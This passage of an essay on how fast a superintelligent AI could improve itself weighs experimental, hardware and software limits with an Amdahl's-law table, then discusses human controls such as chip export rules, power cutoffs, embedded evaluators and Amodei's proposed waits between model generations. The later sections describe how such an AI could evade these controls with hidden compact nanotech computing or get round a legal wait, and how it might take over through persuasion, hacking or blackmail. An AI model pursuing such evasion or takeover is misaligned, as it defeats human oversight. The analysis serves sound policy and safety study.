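They argue only for an increase of 100 to 1,000 times the human level, and would still call it an explosion of sorts if it took a century. The first doubling of intelligence might take two months if the AI ran on ordinary computers, or five years if it needed an expensive, unusual machine.

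Loosemore and Goertzel's best argument about experiments is that two limits rarely hold back research at once. Research today is short of good scientists, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if experiments were also already running as fast as possible, so they can probably go faster. This is convincing, but it doesn't show how much faster. Experiments might have room for a twofold speed-up or a thousandfold one, and the machine needs something close to a thousandfold. Loosemore and Goertzel say that a mind 1,000 times the human level might produce a thousand years of science in one year, but only if the speed of experiments does not become a significant factor. Their answer on software also depends on how fast experiments can go, because developing faster hardware takes a laboratory and experiments.

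The other forecasters emphasize limits that are on Sandberg's list. Hanson's thousands of small insights are a form of software complexity. Erdil questions how much AIs could get out of a fixed amount of hardware and data. In his essay on the limits of intelligence, Amodei puts most weight on experiments and human institutions. None of them expects the speed of light to be the first limit, since it matters mainly for machines that are already very fast or very large.

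### Three assumptions behind the disagreement

Amdahl's law shows why people who agree on the physics can give such different forecasts. Suppose that people would need 100 years of research to build the first replicator, a figure chosen only for illustration. A share e of that time goes on experiments that nobody can shorten, and software makes all the other work S times faster. The project then takes:

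100 × (e + (1 − e)/S) years

| Share of time spent on fixed experiments | Other work 10 times as fast | Other work 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 years | 10 weeks |
| 1% | 11 years | 13 months |
| 10% | 19 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 55 years | 50 years |

The power of the software makes the difference between a decade and ten weeks in the top row, but hardly matters in the bottom row. Someone who expects a takeoff within months has to believe both that software can become very powerful and that almost all the experiments are avoidable, whereas a sceptic has to be right in doubting only one of these.

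The share of fixed experiments is the assumption with the least evidence. No one has measured it for nanotechnology, and it may depend on how clever the experimenter is. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could infer most of what it needs from existing data, which puts his view near the top of the table. Amodei forecasts, at best, a century of progress in biology in five to ten years, which is what the formula gives for a share of 5 to 10 per cent and very fast thought.

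Researchers can more easily investigate how far software can go on its own, because they can watch AI companies automate more of their research. If software alone gave only a tenfold speed-up, the machine would need many more chips to go further. Until nanotechnology worked, those chips would have to come from factories and robots that would at first take about a year to double.

The date of the first working replicator depends on both of these and on matters the formula leaves out, such as the time needed to build laboratories. In a forum discussion titled *What if he just said "Some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing?"*, one participant thought that building enough research facilities could easily take more than a year alone. The fast, diamond-like machines Drexler imagined might not work at all, in which case the waiting time in the table is infinite and the superintelligence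 would have to use something slower. If they do work, the later doublings would add only days or weeks until the superintelligence ran into limits on heat and energy.

### Limits set by other people

People could also slow the machine deliberately. Unlike the other limits, this one depends on who can see what the machine is doing and who can stop it.

Chips are the easiest thing to control now. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and they need equipment from a few suppliers. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei supports restricting China's access to both the chips and the equipment. Energy can also be controlled, since a large data centre needs a grid connection that the power company can cut off. Its size and power use also make it hard to hide.

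Detecting what happens inside the data centre is harder. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for slower improvement of AI so that safety work could keep up. One of its proposals was for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, with the same kind of access as employees, to check how the companies actually trained and used their models.

In November Amodei proposed making each cycle of improvement longer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines possible legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He recommended that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times) reports that Anthropic itself will start with a 14-day wait and may lengthen it later. The company also postponed the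 first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

A wait like this would matter most if everything else were fast. In Burtsev's model, with R = 2, an advantage can double at most once per delay. If the delay is half a year, adding 90 days lengthens the shortest doubling time from six months to nine. If AI had cut the delay to a week, the same 90 days would lengthen the shortest doubling time from one week to 14. The rule would allow about four generations a year, or 26 with Anthropic's 14 days, but it would not limit how much each one improves on the last. Older models could also continue the research during the wait.

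Rivals make such rules hard to keep. Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary, and wants AI research to pause as soon as possible to allow time for one. Amodei and Lifland both assume that governments can still enforce a slowdown, but they disagree about how much one country could achieve alone.

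All these controls could limit the machine early on, while it ran on other people's chips and electricity, but they might not once it had nanotechnology. In the comments on *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky guessed that a cubic metre of molecular computers and about a megawatt of electricity could run more simulated people than a rival group had real researchers. At the 40 watts per square metre that Binder calculated for thin solar film, a megawatt takes about 2.5 hectares, or three to four football pitches. An inspector looking for giant data centres could easily miss it, and no chip supplier or power company could turn it off. If the machine thought 10,000 times faster than a person, a 90-day legal wait would give it the equivalent of about 2,500 years to think, which it could use to check its successor or to find a way round the rule.

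The machine could be vulnerable while developing the first replicator, because it would probably need laboratories, materials and human help that people could notice. People disagree about whether it would have to get through that stage under human control. One participant in the forum discussion assumed that nanotechnology must come before an AI could take over the world, since nanotechnology would otherwise be pointless for a takeover. Another rejected that assumption. If an AI could take control by persuasion, hacking or blackmail, human limits might no longer constrain it long before the first replicator worked.
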